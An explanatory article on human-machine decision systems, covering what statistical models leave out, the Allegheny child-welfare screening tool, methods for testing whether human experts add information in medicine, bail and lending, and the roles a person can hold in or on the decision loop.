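# Human-machine decision systems that leave a person in charge of what the model does not represent

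## What the machine leaves out and why a person stays in the decision

In a human-machine decision system, a statistical model and a person both contribute to the same decision. The model uses recorded data about a case to make a prediction, and the person then makes the choice or can at least change it. Some judges use these systems to set bail, as do some doctors when ordering tests, recruiters when choosing whom to interview, and loan officers when reading credit scores.

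The model predicts one thing from recorded data, and the decision usually depends on more than that. An *unmodelled property* is anything that matters to a decision but is missing from the model's inputs, the outcome it predicts, or the loss function it was trained to minimise. Unmodelled properties are much of the reason to keep a person in the decision. The person may improve the prediction, or may look after something that the model was never set to predict, and people often conflate these two reasons.

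### A hotline that scores calls

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, takes reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. For one class of report, state law lets the county choose whether to investigate ("screen in") or dismiss the report ("screen out"). Staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day, and since August 2016 they have used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a call screener takes the report, checks the details with the caller and against official records, adds anyone else in the household, matches the names to the county's data warehouse and generates a risk score from 1 to 20. The screener and a supervisor then decide. The investigator who later visits the family does not see the score.

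The *features*, or inputs, are the recorded facts that go into the model. In the tool's second version, which replaced the first at the end of 2018, they came from child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and birth records, along with the type of maltreatment alleged. The *target* is the outcome that the model predicts. In that version, it was a child's court-ordered removal from home within two years, according to the method report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019).

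The *objective*, or loss, is the number that training minimizes, such as the rate of wrong predictions. Vaithianathan and colleagues tuned their model on how well it ranked children. When comparing a child who was later removed with one who was not, the second version gave the higher score to the child who was not removed about 24 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The *prediction* is the model's output for a new case. Here it is a probability, which the software converts into a score, with each score covering a twentieth of referrals. The *decision* is whether to investigate, and the rule that links the two is a policy choice. In 2019 the county recommended dismissal for scores below 11 if every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024 it recommended dismissal for scores of 12 and below if every child was at least seven. So a report about a nine-year-old that scored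 11 carried no recommendation in 2019, but in 2024 the software would set it to "screen out" by default. Supervisors can *override* the default, meaning they decide against the machine's recommendation.

### Four kinds of unmodelled property

A screener can learn *side information* on the telephone, meaning facts about a case that the person has and the model does not. For example, a caller may mention that a violent former partner moved back in last night, which no county database records yet. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool as intended to help when the call is vague or incomplete, which presumes that the call may be enough in other cases.

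*Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) includes side information in a formal model of decisions. The machine turns a case x into advice γ(x), and the person takes an action a = h(γ(x), s), where s is the side information and h describes how the person chooses an action from the advice and s. If s is informative about the outcome, the person may outperform the machine. The paper also points out that a bare prediction reduces everything in x to one number, which limits what a person can do with s.

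A model's objective can leave out something the decision-maker values, even when its inputs include every relevant fact. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, calls such values omitted payoffs. A model may predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, while the judge also cares about violent crime and about racial inequity in who goes to jail. On the hotline, an investigation burdens a family even when it finds nothing. The county lists reducing needless investigations among the tool's aims, but the tool ranks children by their chance of removal, which doesn't account for that burden.

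De-Arteaga and colleagues list other considerations that the score leaves out, including the resources available and any recent investigation of the family. A screener who knows that a colleague closed a case on the same household last week can dismiss a high-scoring report and still believe the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that *reliance* (how far a person's decision follows the machine's output) is a poor measure of trust whenever the machine's objective omits payoffs.

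The outcome recorded in the data can also differ from the one people care about. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The method report describes it as the likelihood of removal from home. The two overlap, but harm can go unreported, and a removal depends on what caseworkers and courts do. Vaithianathan and colleagues concede that true maltreatment rates are hard or impossible to determine, and that the model may therefore be predicting how institutions respond to a family.

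The tool's first version had a worse gap. It also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and children could score high on that model because they were caught up in custody disputes, where the same complaint comes in repeatedly. The developers dropped that prediction. They also compared scores with hospital records and found that the odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after others. As a check, they ran the same comparison for cancer, which should be unrelated to abuse. The cancer odds ratio was 1.23 for all children, with a margin of error that included 1, meaning no difference. For non-Black children alone it was 1.68 and the margin excluded 1, so the result of the check was less clear-cut than the report's summary suggests.

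A model also leaves out faults in its inputs and changes in the world since it was trained. After the Allegheny tool went live, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a history of contact with an agency could look like no history. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but the errors moved some across the threshold at which dismissing a report required a supervisor's approval.

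The agencies that supply the data also changed how they classified behavioural-health diagnoses, and the developers had to drop most of those fields from the second version because old and new records no longer matched. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes this as normal for statistical rules. Technology companies constantly retrain their models to keep up, while medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years.

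### The broken leg and the option to abstain

The argument over whether a person adds anything is older than machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl deliberately framed it narrowly, asking whether a formula or an expert's judgment predicts more accurately, given a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed body of data. He sided with the formula, and later reviews have mostly agreed. Recht reports a 2000 review of 136 predictions in which formulas won by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent, the two came out close in 48 percent, and experts were clearly ahead in under 6 percent. Even simple formulas could do well. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by counting how many of 21 favourable facts applied to each man. His scores identified both the men who would violate parole and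 those who would not about as well as whichever of two prison psychiatrists was better at each task.

Meehl also supplied the best-known exception. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will drop the estimate to nearly zero, while the table's estimate will still be 90 percent. Meehl accepted that experts may notice such things, but he said that once an expert turns a hunch into a definite guess, someone can count how often guesses of that sort come true.

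Recht's account of why formulas win shows how much that reply concedes. Take all the cases that share the same record x, and let q be the fraction of them in which the outcome happened. Let S(p, y) be the penalty for predicting p when the result is y, with y equal to 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. Giving every case in the group the prediction p costs on average

q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

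The best p therefore depends only on q and the penalty. With squared error, S = (p − y)², the best p is q itself, the past rate. If the judges score a contest by averages and the future resembles the past, counting is the best strategy for anyone limited to x.

The broken leg is a fact outside x. It splits the group in two, and each part has its own rate. Suppose Glotz has a broken leg on one Friday in a hundred. Predicting the table's 0.9 every Friday gives an average squared error of 0.09. A forecaster who predicts zero on the broken-leg Fridays and the correct rate on the rest reduces that to about 0.082. But if the same forecaster also follows hunches on ordinary Fridays and says 0.7 instead of 0.9, the average error rises to about 0.125, which is worse than the table's, even though the forecaster knew something true and important that the table lacked. Meehl's question was also about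 experts and formulas with the same data, so the long run of results in favour of formulas is mainly evidence about how people combine facts. It is weaker evidence about what a person could add with a fact that the formula never had.

Three years after Meehl's book, C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, proposed that a classifier could decline to answer. Under his rule, it abstains when the risk of error in its most probable answer outweighs the downside of not answering. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces the research field to 1970, when Chow published a second paper on the subject. When a model abstains and passes the case to a person, this is called *deferral*.

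Later work added a second ground for abstaining. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases where a mistake is likely, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data. Neither would catch Professor Glotz's broken leg. The table's prediction has high confidence, and because the leg is not in its data, this Friday looks like every other. A model can abstain only based on its inputs, so a person who waits for it to abstain will miss many of the cases in which side information matters most.

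### A boundary that moves, and a part that does not

Whether a fact counts as side information depends on the system. Screeners had long relied heavily on the allegation, but the first version of the Allegheny tool did not take it as an input. The second version did, so the same sentence from a caller could be side information in 2017 and partly an input in 2019.

Models can use more and more of the information that once only a person could take in. Meehl remarked in 1986 that computers could barely recognise printed characters. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed electronic health records, and that what counts as machine-readable grows daily. Current models also accept speech and images, so a county could feed in an investigator's photographs or the recording of a call, including the caller's tone of voice. Models will still lack some facts because nobody records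 them or because they come up after the model has run. But a design that relies on the person knowing more than the model has to be checked again each time the model receives new kinds of input.

Omitted payoffs are different, because more data does not add them to the objective. In the formula above, more inputs split the cases into finer groups and push each q towards 0 or 1, which improves the predictions, but the penalty S still contains only the prediction and the outcome. If S omits the burden on a wrongly investigated family, even a model that predicted every removal perfectly would give that burden no weight until someone rewrote the objective. More data does not close a gap in the label either, since a better model of court-ordered removal still predicts only court-ordered removal. Each new data feed also adds a possible failure, because it can silently return zeros.

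### Two reasons for keeping a person

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) separates two reasons people give for human involvement. One is domain knowledge, meaning a person's understanding of the problem and any additional information they observe. If this reason holds, the person and the model together should predict more accurately than either does alone, which researchers call *complementarity*. The other reason is accountability, or simply comfort; the European Union's draft AI law of 2021 required people to retain authority in high-risk uses. Accountability is part of a broader aim, control over what the model does not predict, which can justify human involvement even if the person adds nothing to accuracy.

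A person can predict risk well without weighing families' interests well, and the reverse is also true. Suppose screeners who use what they hear on the telephone rank children by risk of removal better than the score does. By Meehl's standard, this justifies their role in the decision. They may still send investigators more readily to poor families than to rich ones at the same level of risk, and a test of accuracy might not detect it. A supervisor, meanwhile, might dismiss a high-scoring report because an investigation has only just ended. If a court removes the child a year later, the accuracy test records an error, even though the supervisor may have weighed the family's interests exactly as the county would want.

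A person put in charge of a value may still fail to protect it. Gillis and colleagues asked people to estimate test-takers' mathematics scores from their age, gender and education, and gave them a machine-supplied average for similar test-takers. When the average pooled men and women, participants rated women lower than men overall, although the women had done better. When the machine supplied separate averages by gender, the difference in ratings was indistinguishable from zero. Removing gender from a model is a common way to make its predictions fairer, but here it left the participants' own mistaken beliefs uncorrected. The results are preliminary and concern one low-stakes task, but they suggest that fairness has to be measured in the final decision.

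When people can count a value and agree on it, such as a limit on the gap in investigation rates between two groups, there is a good case for putting it into the model's objective instead of relying on a person to protect it. The case is weaker when the value is disputed or becomes apparent only in a particular case. Recht adds that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no actuarial evaluation captures, and that the people affected by a decision care more about its impact on them than about the average. His argument supports leaving room for discretion, but it does not show that a given official uses that discretion well, because an override made out of concern for a family and one made out of prejudice can look the same in the records. To tell them apart, the county would first have to write down what its screeners are there to protect, and then measure how well they protect it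 separately from how well they predict removals.

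## Testing whether people know something the machine does not

It is easier to test whether call screeners improve the prediction of removals than whether they protect families' interests. The obvious test, comparing error rates, can mislead, and *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a small example. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a recorded fact X, an unrecorded fact U and some noise. A model sees only X and makes the best possible use of it. An expert sees both X and U but notices only whether each is above or below average. The expert may well make more errors than the model, but the expert's predictions still contain information about U that no model limited to X could supply.

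The test checks whether the expert's prediction Ŷ helps predict the outcome Y among cases with the same record X. The null hypothesis is that Ŷ and Y are independent given X.

### Swapping predictions between look-alike cases

The test needs a set of past cases, each with its record, the expert's prediction and the outcome. The analyst pairs cases whose records are identical, or as close as possible. For each pair, the analyst tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two predictions, leaving the records and outcomes in place. One pass through all the pairs produces one shuffled data set, and the analyst repeats the process to make, say, 1,000 of them.

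The last step is to compare the expert's error on the real data with the error on each shuffle. If the expert knew nothing beyond the record, swapping predictions between two look-alike cases would be as likely to raise the error as to lower it, so the real data would look like one more shuffle. If the real error is lower than in nearly all the shuffles, the expert was distinguishing between cases that look alike in the record.

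Take ten pairs of patients with identical records within each pair. In every pair one patient turned out to need hospital treatment and the other did not, and the doctor admitted only one of the two. The doctor chose correctly in nine pairs. Shuffling gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely arrangements, of which one is right in all ten pairs and ten are right in nine. A doctor with no extra information would therefore do at least this well with probability 11/1024, or about 1 percent. (The published procedure settles ties by coin toss, which makes its figure a little smaller.)

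Swapping the two decisions in a pair leaves the error unchanged if both patients had the same outcome or received the same decision, so those pairs provide no evidence. In every other pair, the swap either adds one missed patient and one needless admission or removes one of each. The result therefore doesn't depend on how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

Exact matches become scarce as the record gets longer. With approximate matches, an expert may treat two patients differently because of a recorded difference, and the test can then raise a false alarm. Alur and colleagues bound this risk. For an analyst who wants a false-alarm rate of α and uses L pairs and K shuffles, the true rate is at most

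α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1),

where ε is how far the worst-matched pair departs from a fair coin toss. With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, the term in square brackets is already about 0.095. For a model with thousands of inputs, this version of the test is close to unusable.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They compared the doctors' decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Guidelines recommend the score for deciding who can safely go home. They counted a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to come back within 30 days.

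The doctors did poorly on accuracy. They admitted 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent had one of those outcomes. Their decisions were right 55 percent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time and caught 98 percent of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99 percent.

The swap test, however, showed that the doctors knew something that the score's nine inputs did not contain. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in two. The p-value was below 0.001, about as low as 1,000 shuffles can produce. The doctors may have known, for example, which patients took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The score ignores these drugs, and a patient's file may not mention them.

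The swap changed nothing in the other 956 pairs, which is unsurprising when doctors admit nearly everyone. The test is strong evidence that the extra information exists, but only weakly supports the claim that it is worth much. The result applies only to these nine inputs.

### Groups that no available model can split

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, dropped the need for identical records. They start from a class F of models that someone could realistically use, such as all small decision trees, and look for groups of cases within which none of those models is any help. Formally, a set S of records is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in F,

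|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. When α is small, every model in F makes predictions that are nearly useless inside S, even if they were useful for sorting cases into S.

The method divides all past cases into such sets. Within each set, it fits a line that predicts the outcome from the expert's answer alone. For a new case, it finds the set the case belongs to and uses that set's line to predict the outcome from the expert's answer. If the expert's answers in a set carry no linear information about the outcome, the line is flat and the answer does not affect the prediction.

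The main theorem puts a floor under the gain. In set k, the line's average squared error is lower than that of any model in F by at least

4 · Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

The guaranteed improvement grows with the square of the covariance between the expert's answers and the outcome among cases that the models cannot separate. The factor of 4 arises because a fitted line reduces squared error by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the expert's answers, and the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most a quarter. The 2α allows for the little that the models can still predict inside the set.

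Suppose half the patients in a set are ill, and a doctor correctly classifies 80 percent of the ill patients and 80 percent of the healthy ones. If the models cannot distinguish between the two groups, their best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for every patient, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The covariance between the doctor's answers and the truth is 0.15, so the guaranteed gain from using those answers is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, which reduces the error to 0.16.

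The three researchers tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from a public competition's leaderboard and three radiologists to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the models'. But all eight models answered yes for 148 of the patients, or 29.6 percent, so their answers could not show which patients in that group had the condition. The radiologists' answers did help distinguish them. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9 percent of the patients in the group who did not have the condition, while confirming 84.0 percent of those who did.

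Replacing the models' answer with a radiologist's for those 148 patients would have gained one correct answer or lost nine, depending on the radiologist. The published rates imply that 106 of the patients had the condition and 42 did not, so the models, which answered yes for all of them, were right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. Their answers did contain information that could make a probability estimate more accurate. For the radiologist quoted above, the theorem guarantees a reduction of about 0.012 in a squared error of about 0.20.

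The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage did not come from side information. They picked up something in the image that those eight models had not learned, and a better model might learn it. Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound, because a treating doctor can also examine the patient. However, the experiment used the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth, so some of the advantage may come from a shared way of reading X-rays.

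*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) returned to the emergency-room data and found similarly mixed results. It sorted patients into seven groups that no decision tree of up to three levels could usefully split. The doctors' decisions were still informative within groups, but adding them reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 among 724 patients held back for testing, a difference within the margin of error.

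The groups were more useful for deciding when to ask a doctor. One policy consulted the doctor for a single group and automated the other 86 percent of decisions. It cut the share of low-risk patients admitted needlessly from 77.0 to 53.6 percent. But it caught only 97.4 percent of serious cases, below the guidelines' recommended minimum of 99 percent.

### Information that changes no decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) object in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that tests of this kind measure the wrong thing. Suppose that missing a disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, so a doctor should treat anyone whose chance of having the disease is above one in six. The model estimates a patient's chance at 60 percent, and a radiologist lowers it to 30. The prediction may be much better, but the patient gets the same treatment. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold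 would be one half, and the radiologist's opinion would have changed the decision.

Their alternative, *boundary regret*, is the loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing from the person:

V(b′) − r_a · b′.

b′ is the set of probabilities after the person has spoken, V(b′) is the expected reward of the best action given those probabilities, and r_a · b′ is the expected reward of the action a that the model alone would have chosen. The regret is zero unless the person's information moves the probabilities across a threshold. Its average over everything the person might say equals the value of asking.

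Shah and colleagues tested this with an image classifier and five radiologists reading for five chest conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. With equal penalties for false alarms and misses, asking a radiologist tended to be worth most in the cases where the radiologist improved the prediction most, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, estimated boundary regret was zero for every patient in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most sharply, 97 percent had an estimated boundary regret of zero.

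The objection is right, and it applies to the X-ray result above. But calculating boundary regret requires a list of penalties, and when people disagree about the penalties, information that makes no difference under one list may change the decision under another. A hospital could reasonably run the swap test first to learn whether its doctors know anything the model does not, and then work out whether that knowledge would change any decisions under penalties it is prepared to defend.

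The same approach can identify information that the person or the AI is failing to use. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from seeing the human's decision as well as the AI's, and how much each cue would add to either. Their data came from people judging whether videos were deepfakes. Of seven cues, a flickering face would have added the most to the people's decisions and the least to the AI's, because the AI was already using it. Showing people the AI's verdict reduced that difference but did not eliminate it.

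### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

All these methods require knowing how each case turned out, but the decision often makes that impossible. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have missed it if released. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels* because they are known only when an earlier decision allowed them to occur. The emergency-room study largely avoided this problem because the hospitals could see which patients came back after going home, and a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually chose the treatment for those who stayed.

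A related problem arises when the decision changes the outcome. If a college adviser correctly sees that a student is about to drop out and persuades her to stay, the adviser's prediction turns out to be false. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) extends the question of human expertise to such interventions, using records of advisers' decisions from a trial of algorithm-assisted advising.

The hidden-outcome problem applies fully to bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of cases. Finding out whether the overrides helped requires knowing how the defendants whom the algorithm would have released would have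 behaved on release, which could not be observed for those who were in jail.

They work around this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases 80 percent of defendants is compared with a rule that releases the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm's designers only in strictness then performs the same as the algorithm, so any difference in results comes from ranking defendants differently.

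The other part uses the rota, which assigns judges to defendants more or less at random within a shift. Every judge therefore sees a similar mix of people, but some release far more of them than others. The researchers take all defendants below a given risk score and plot, for each judge, the share released against the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among those released. They draw a line through the points and read off its value at 100 percent release, which estimates the misconduct rate if the whole group had been released. They repeat this for a range of score cutoffs.

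The result depends heavily on the random assignment. When the researchers set it aside and assumed either the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, they could only place the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm between 0 and 98 percent.

They used it to estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with a standard error of six percentage points. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 points. About 69 percent of judges would have done better by picking at random whom to release, with a standard error of 14 points. The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and generally on fairness, which the study measured as the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

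Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so the differences between judges are not just luck. However, the estimates are too noisy to identify the good judges with confidence.

Better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted much. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges cut their release rate for other defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next few shifts, while the better judges barely changed theirs. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker judges gave more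 to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

It is doubtful that much of the judges' "private" information was knowledge only a person could have. Judges in this city generally decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. Much of the information was text that a simple points score ignored but a current language model could read.

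### Loan officers and soft information

A more recent case comes from a Chinese small-business lender that fully automated its lending in 2021 and brought loan officers back in mid-2023, partly because it wanted customers whom the data described less well. Its AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then talks with the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the decision.

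Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, compared with an estimated 12,109 on the AI's. Results varied widely, and the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43 percent of the loans.

Officers did better when their notes contained *soft information*, facts that are hard to put into a database. For example, one officer wrote that a borrower's son strongly supported the business and might help to repay. When notes mentioned family support, the officer's contribution was higher by nearly 0.5 percent of the sum lent. It was about 1 percent lower when the officer and borrower came from the same hometown, which suggests favouritism. It was about 1.5 percent lower when the borrower also had loans elsewhere, a complicated case that the AI should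 handle well. Officers also did slightly worse at the busiest hours of the day.

In July 2024 the company began including loan quality in officers' evaluations. After that, notes about family support and business prospects became more valuable and the penalty for hometown ties shrank, but losses on borrowers with other loans grew.

The evidence that soft information helps is useful but less solid than the bail study, because the AI's profit is hypothetical. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms and would have borrowed in proportion to the limit it proposed. For the roughly 61 percent of loans that the AI advised refusing, they assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at an average rate. The officers' advantage also came mainly from lending larger sums, so it depends on the assumption about defaults. Because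 the data contain only approved loans, the comparison leaves out any benefit from officers wisely refusing loans that the AI had approved, although the company told the researchers that such refusals are rare.

### Values that the outcome leaves out

Every method in this section tests whether a person has information about a recorded outcome, such as a hospital treatment, a missed court date or a profit, so none can show whether the person protects something that the outcome does not record. If recent investigations have no bearing on later removals, the swap test will find no expertise in the hotline supervisor who spares a family a second investigation. The lender's records have the same gap. Its collectors may try to shame a defaulting borrower into paying by contacting his relatives and business associates. If an officer approved a smaller loan to spare a family that risk and the borrower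 went on to repay, the officer would count as having destroyed value.

A person can also pass the swap test because of prejudice. Suppose that courts remove children from poor families more readily than from rich ones for the same conduct, and that the model has no data on income. A screener who is prejudiced against poor families will then predict removals better than the model. Her decisions will track the outcome among families with identical records, and anyone relying on the test will mistake her prejudice for knowledge.

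Alur and colleagues warn that their test measures only accuracy and that a negative result is not a recommendation to automate. The bail researchers separately measured one value besides accuracy, the racial gap in release, but they used arrests and missed court dates to decide which defendants were alike, so their measure would reflect any bias in who gets arrested.

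## Choosing the person's role

A designer has to decide which cases the person will see and what the person may do about them. A screener can use the fact that a violent former partner has moved back in only if she takes the phone call and is allowed to act on what she hears. Someone who reviews monthly totals would never learn about the partner, but might notice that the county investigates one group of families more often than another.

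### Seven roles

A *checker* looks at the model's output for a case and accepts or rejects it. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine people and models, write the role as a function:

ρ_H : X × Y_M × Z × F_M → {accept, reject}.

X is the recorded data about the case, Y_M is the model's prediction, Z is the person's own expertise or side information, and F_M is the family of functions to which the model belongs. Many checkers cannot inspect the model or do not try to, so they do not use F_M. If Z is also empty, the checker has the same material as the model, and any gain must come from interpreting that material better.

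Software that lets a person only "accept" or "reject" may offer too few options. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* that child-welfare screeners sometimes telephone other people connected with a case before they decide, and such software has no option for that.

A *decision-maker with advice* judges the case itself and treats the model's output as one input, as the bail judges did. An *expert on deferred cases* decides only the cases that the model hands over. A *chooser* picks from the model's short list of answers. A *source of judgement* gives an opinion, such as a probability, which a formula combines with the model's prediction.

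A *teacher* supplies labels or corrections that train the model. Punzi and colleagues describe a question-answering system that wrongly answered that a magnet can pick up a penny. The user pointed out that copper is not magnetic. The system stored the correction and answered correctly the next time without retraining. Other systems show which inputs drove a prediction, let the person mark some as irrelevant, and retrain the model accordingly.

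An *auditor* reviews results in bulk and changes how the system works from then on. One person can hold several of these roles at once.

### How two surveys divide the field

Punzi and colleagues sort systems by how closely the person and the model interact. In "human overseeing", the model predicts and the person accepts or rejects the prediction. In "learning to abstain", another component sends each case to either the person or the model. In "learning together", the person and the model correct each other's reasoning over repeated rounds. Punzi and colleagues present these as steps towards greater human control, but it is doubtful that learning to abstain gives the person more control than overseeing does. A person who receives only deferred cases has no say in the others, while an overseer may see them all. They also concede that learning to abstain adds little to the human role, because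 the machine alone decides which cases to pass on.

Rastogi and colleagues sort the differences between people and models into four categories: how they define the task, what information they take in, how they process it and what they can produce. Side information falls under the information they take in. Omitted payoffs fall under task definition, as do recorded outcomes that differ from the one people care about. For example, a hospital tool used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need, which led to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. Faulty and outdated data have no category of their own, although the survey notes that models cope badly when conditions change.

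The same survey also divides systems by how they combine the two judgements. For each case, the joint decision is a weighted average,

π = w_H · π_H + w_M · π_M,

where π_H and π_M are the person's and the model's decisions and the weights add up to 1. If one weight is always 1 and the other 0, the system is routing cases, as in deferral. If both lie between 0 and 1, the person and the model decide each case jointly.

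Rastogi and colleagues simulated a person and a model predicting an outcome from ten equally important facts, some of which both could see. When they shared few facts, the best combination tended to draw on both predictions in each case. When they shared most facts, it more often relied on whichever prediction was better for that case. Averaging helps most when one prediction is too high and the other too low. In this set-up, that happens in about 45 percent of cases when they share no facts and 33 percent when they share eight. The simulation used no real people and found the best weights for each case, which a working system could only estimate. It still suggests that routing each case to either the person or the model wastes more when the person knows a lot that the model does not.

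### In, on and over the loop

Laws and company policies usually describe these roles by the person's position relative to a "loop". The phrase "human in the loop" has several origins, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). In aviation, the person had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person had to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the person's interactions helped train the model. An instruction to "keep a human in the loop" could refer to any of these jobs.

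Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is *in* the loop if no decision comes out without them, and *on* the loop if the decision takes effect unless they stop or change it. Suppose the hotline software marks a report "screen out". If a supervisor has to confirm that before the case closes, she is in the loop. If the case closes unless she objects, she is on the loop, even though her screen may look the same.

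"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's data-protection regulator, the PDPC, treats "over" and "on" as the same thing. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use "over" for someone who sets objectives and reviews overall performance, which makes that person an auditor. They warn that such a person learns of harm to individuals late. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use the term "in command" instead, which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains as holding ultimate authority over the system.

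None of these labels shows that the person is doing the job. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without looking at it is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but Baum and Laux do not count this as oversight.

### What each role allows

The table shows what a person in each role can still do about the four kinds of unmodelled property. "Wrong target" means the recorded outcome differs from the one people care about, and "bad data" covers faulty inputs and changes since training.

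| Role | Cases the person sees | Who has the last word | What the person can act on | What the role assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Every output, or those picked for review | The person | All four, where they show in a single case | Examines each output instead of approving from habit |
| Expert on deferred cases | Only those the model passes on | The person on those, the model on the rest | All four in deferred cases, none in the others | Does better than the model on those cases, and will go on doing so |
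| Decision-maker with advice | Every case | The person | All four, where they show in a single case | Knows when to follow the advice and what it already takes into account |
| Chooser from a short list | Every case | The person, within the list | Side information and omitted payoffs, if they favour a listed answer | Can tell which listed answer is right |
| Source of a judgement | Every case that the formula covers | The formula | Mainly side information, as far as the weights allow | Judges independently and as reliably as in the past |
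| Teacher | Training examples, or outputs picked for correction | The model | Any of the four that recurs and fits into a label or correction | Gives correct and consistent labels |
| Auditor | Results for many cases, plus any sample read in full | The auditor on future use, others on each case | Wrong targets, bad data, and payoffs that show in totals | Has trustworthy outcomes and can get the system changed |

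Whether a system works at all can depend on the assumptions in the last column. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) illustrates this for the advice role with two equally common groups of patients. The doctor's average error is 1.0 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, while the algorithm's is 0.35 and 0.65. Across both groups, the doctor's average error is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5.

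If the doctor gives her own view a weight of 90 percent in the group where she is weak and 10 percent where she is strong, the combined error is 0.79, worse than either alone. With weights of 25 and 75 percent, it falls to 0.53, still slightly worse than the algorithm. In another example, where the doctor's errors are 1.15 and 0.35 and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8, the same weights give a combined error of 0.45, better than either alone.

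Even in that successful case, the algorithm's help raises the error in the second group from 0.35, with the doctor alone, to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. To beat the algorithm overall, the combination must beat it in at least one group, and it can do so only where the person is better than the algorithm. In that group, the combined result is worse than the person's own unless the person ignores the algorithm completely.

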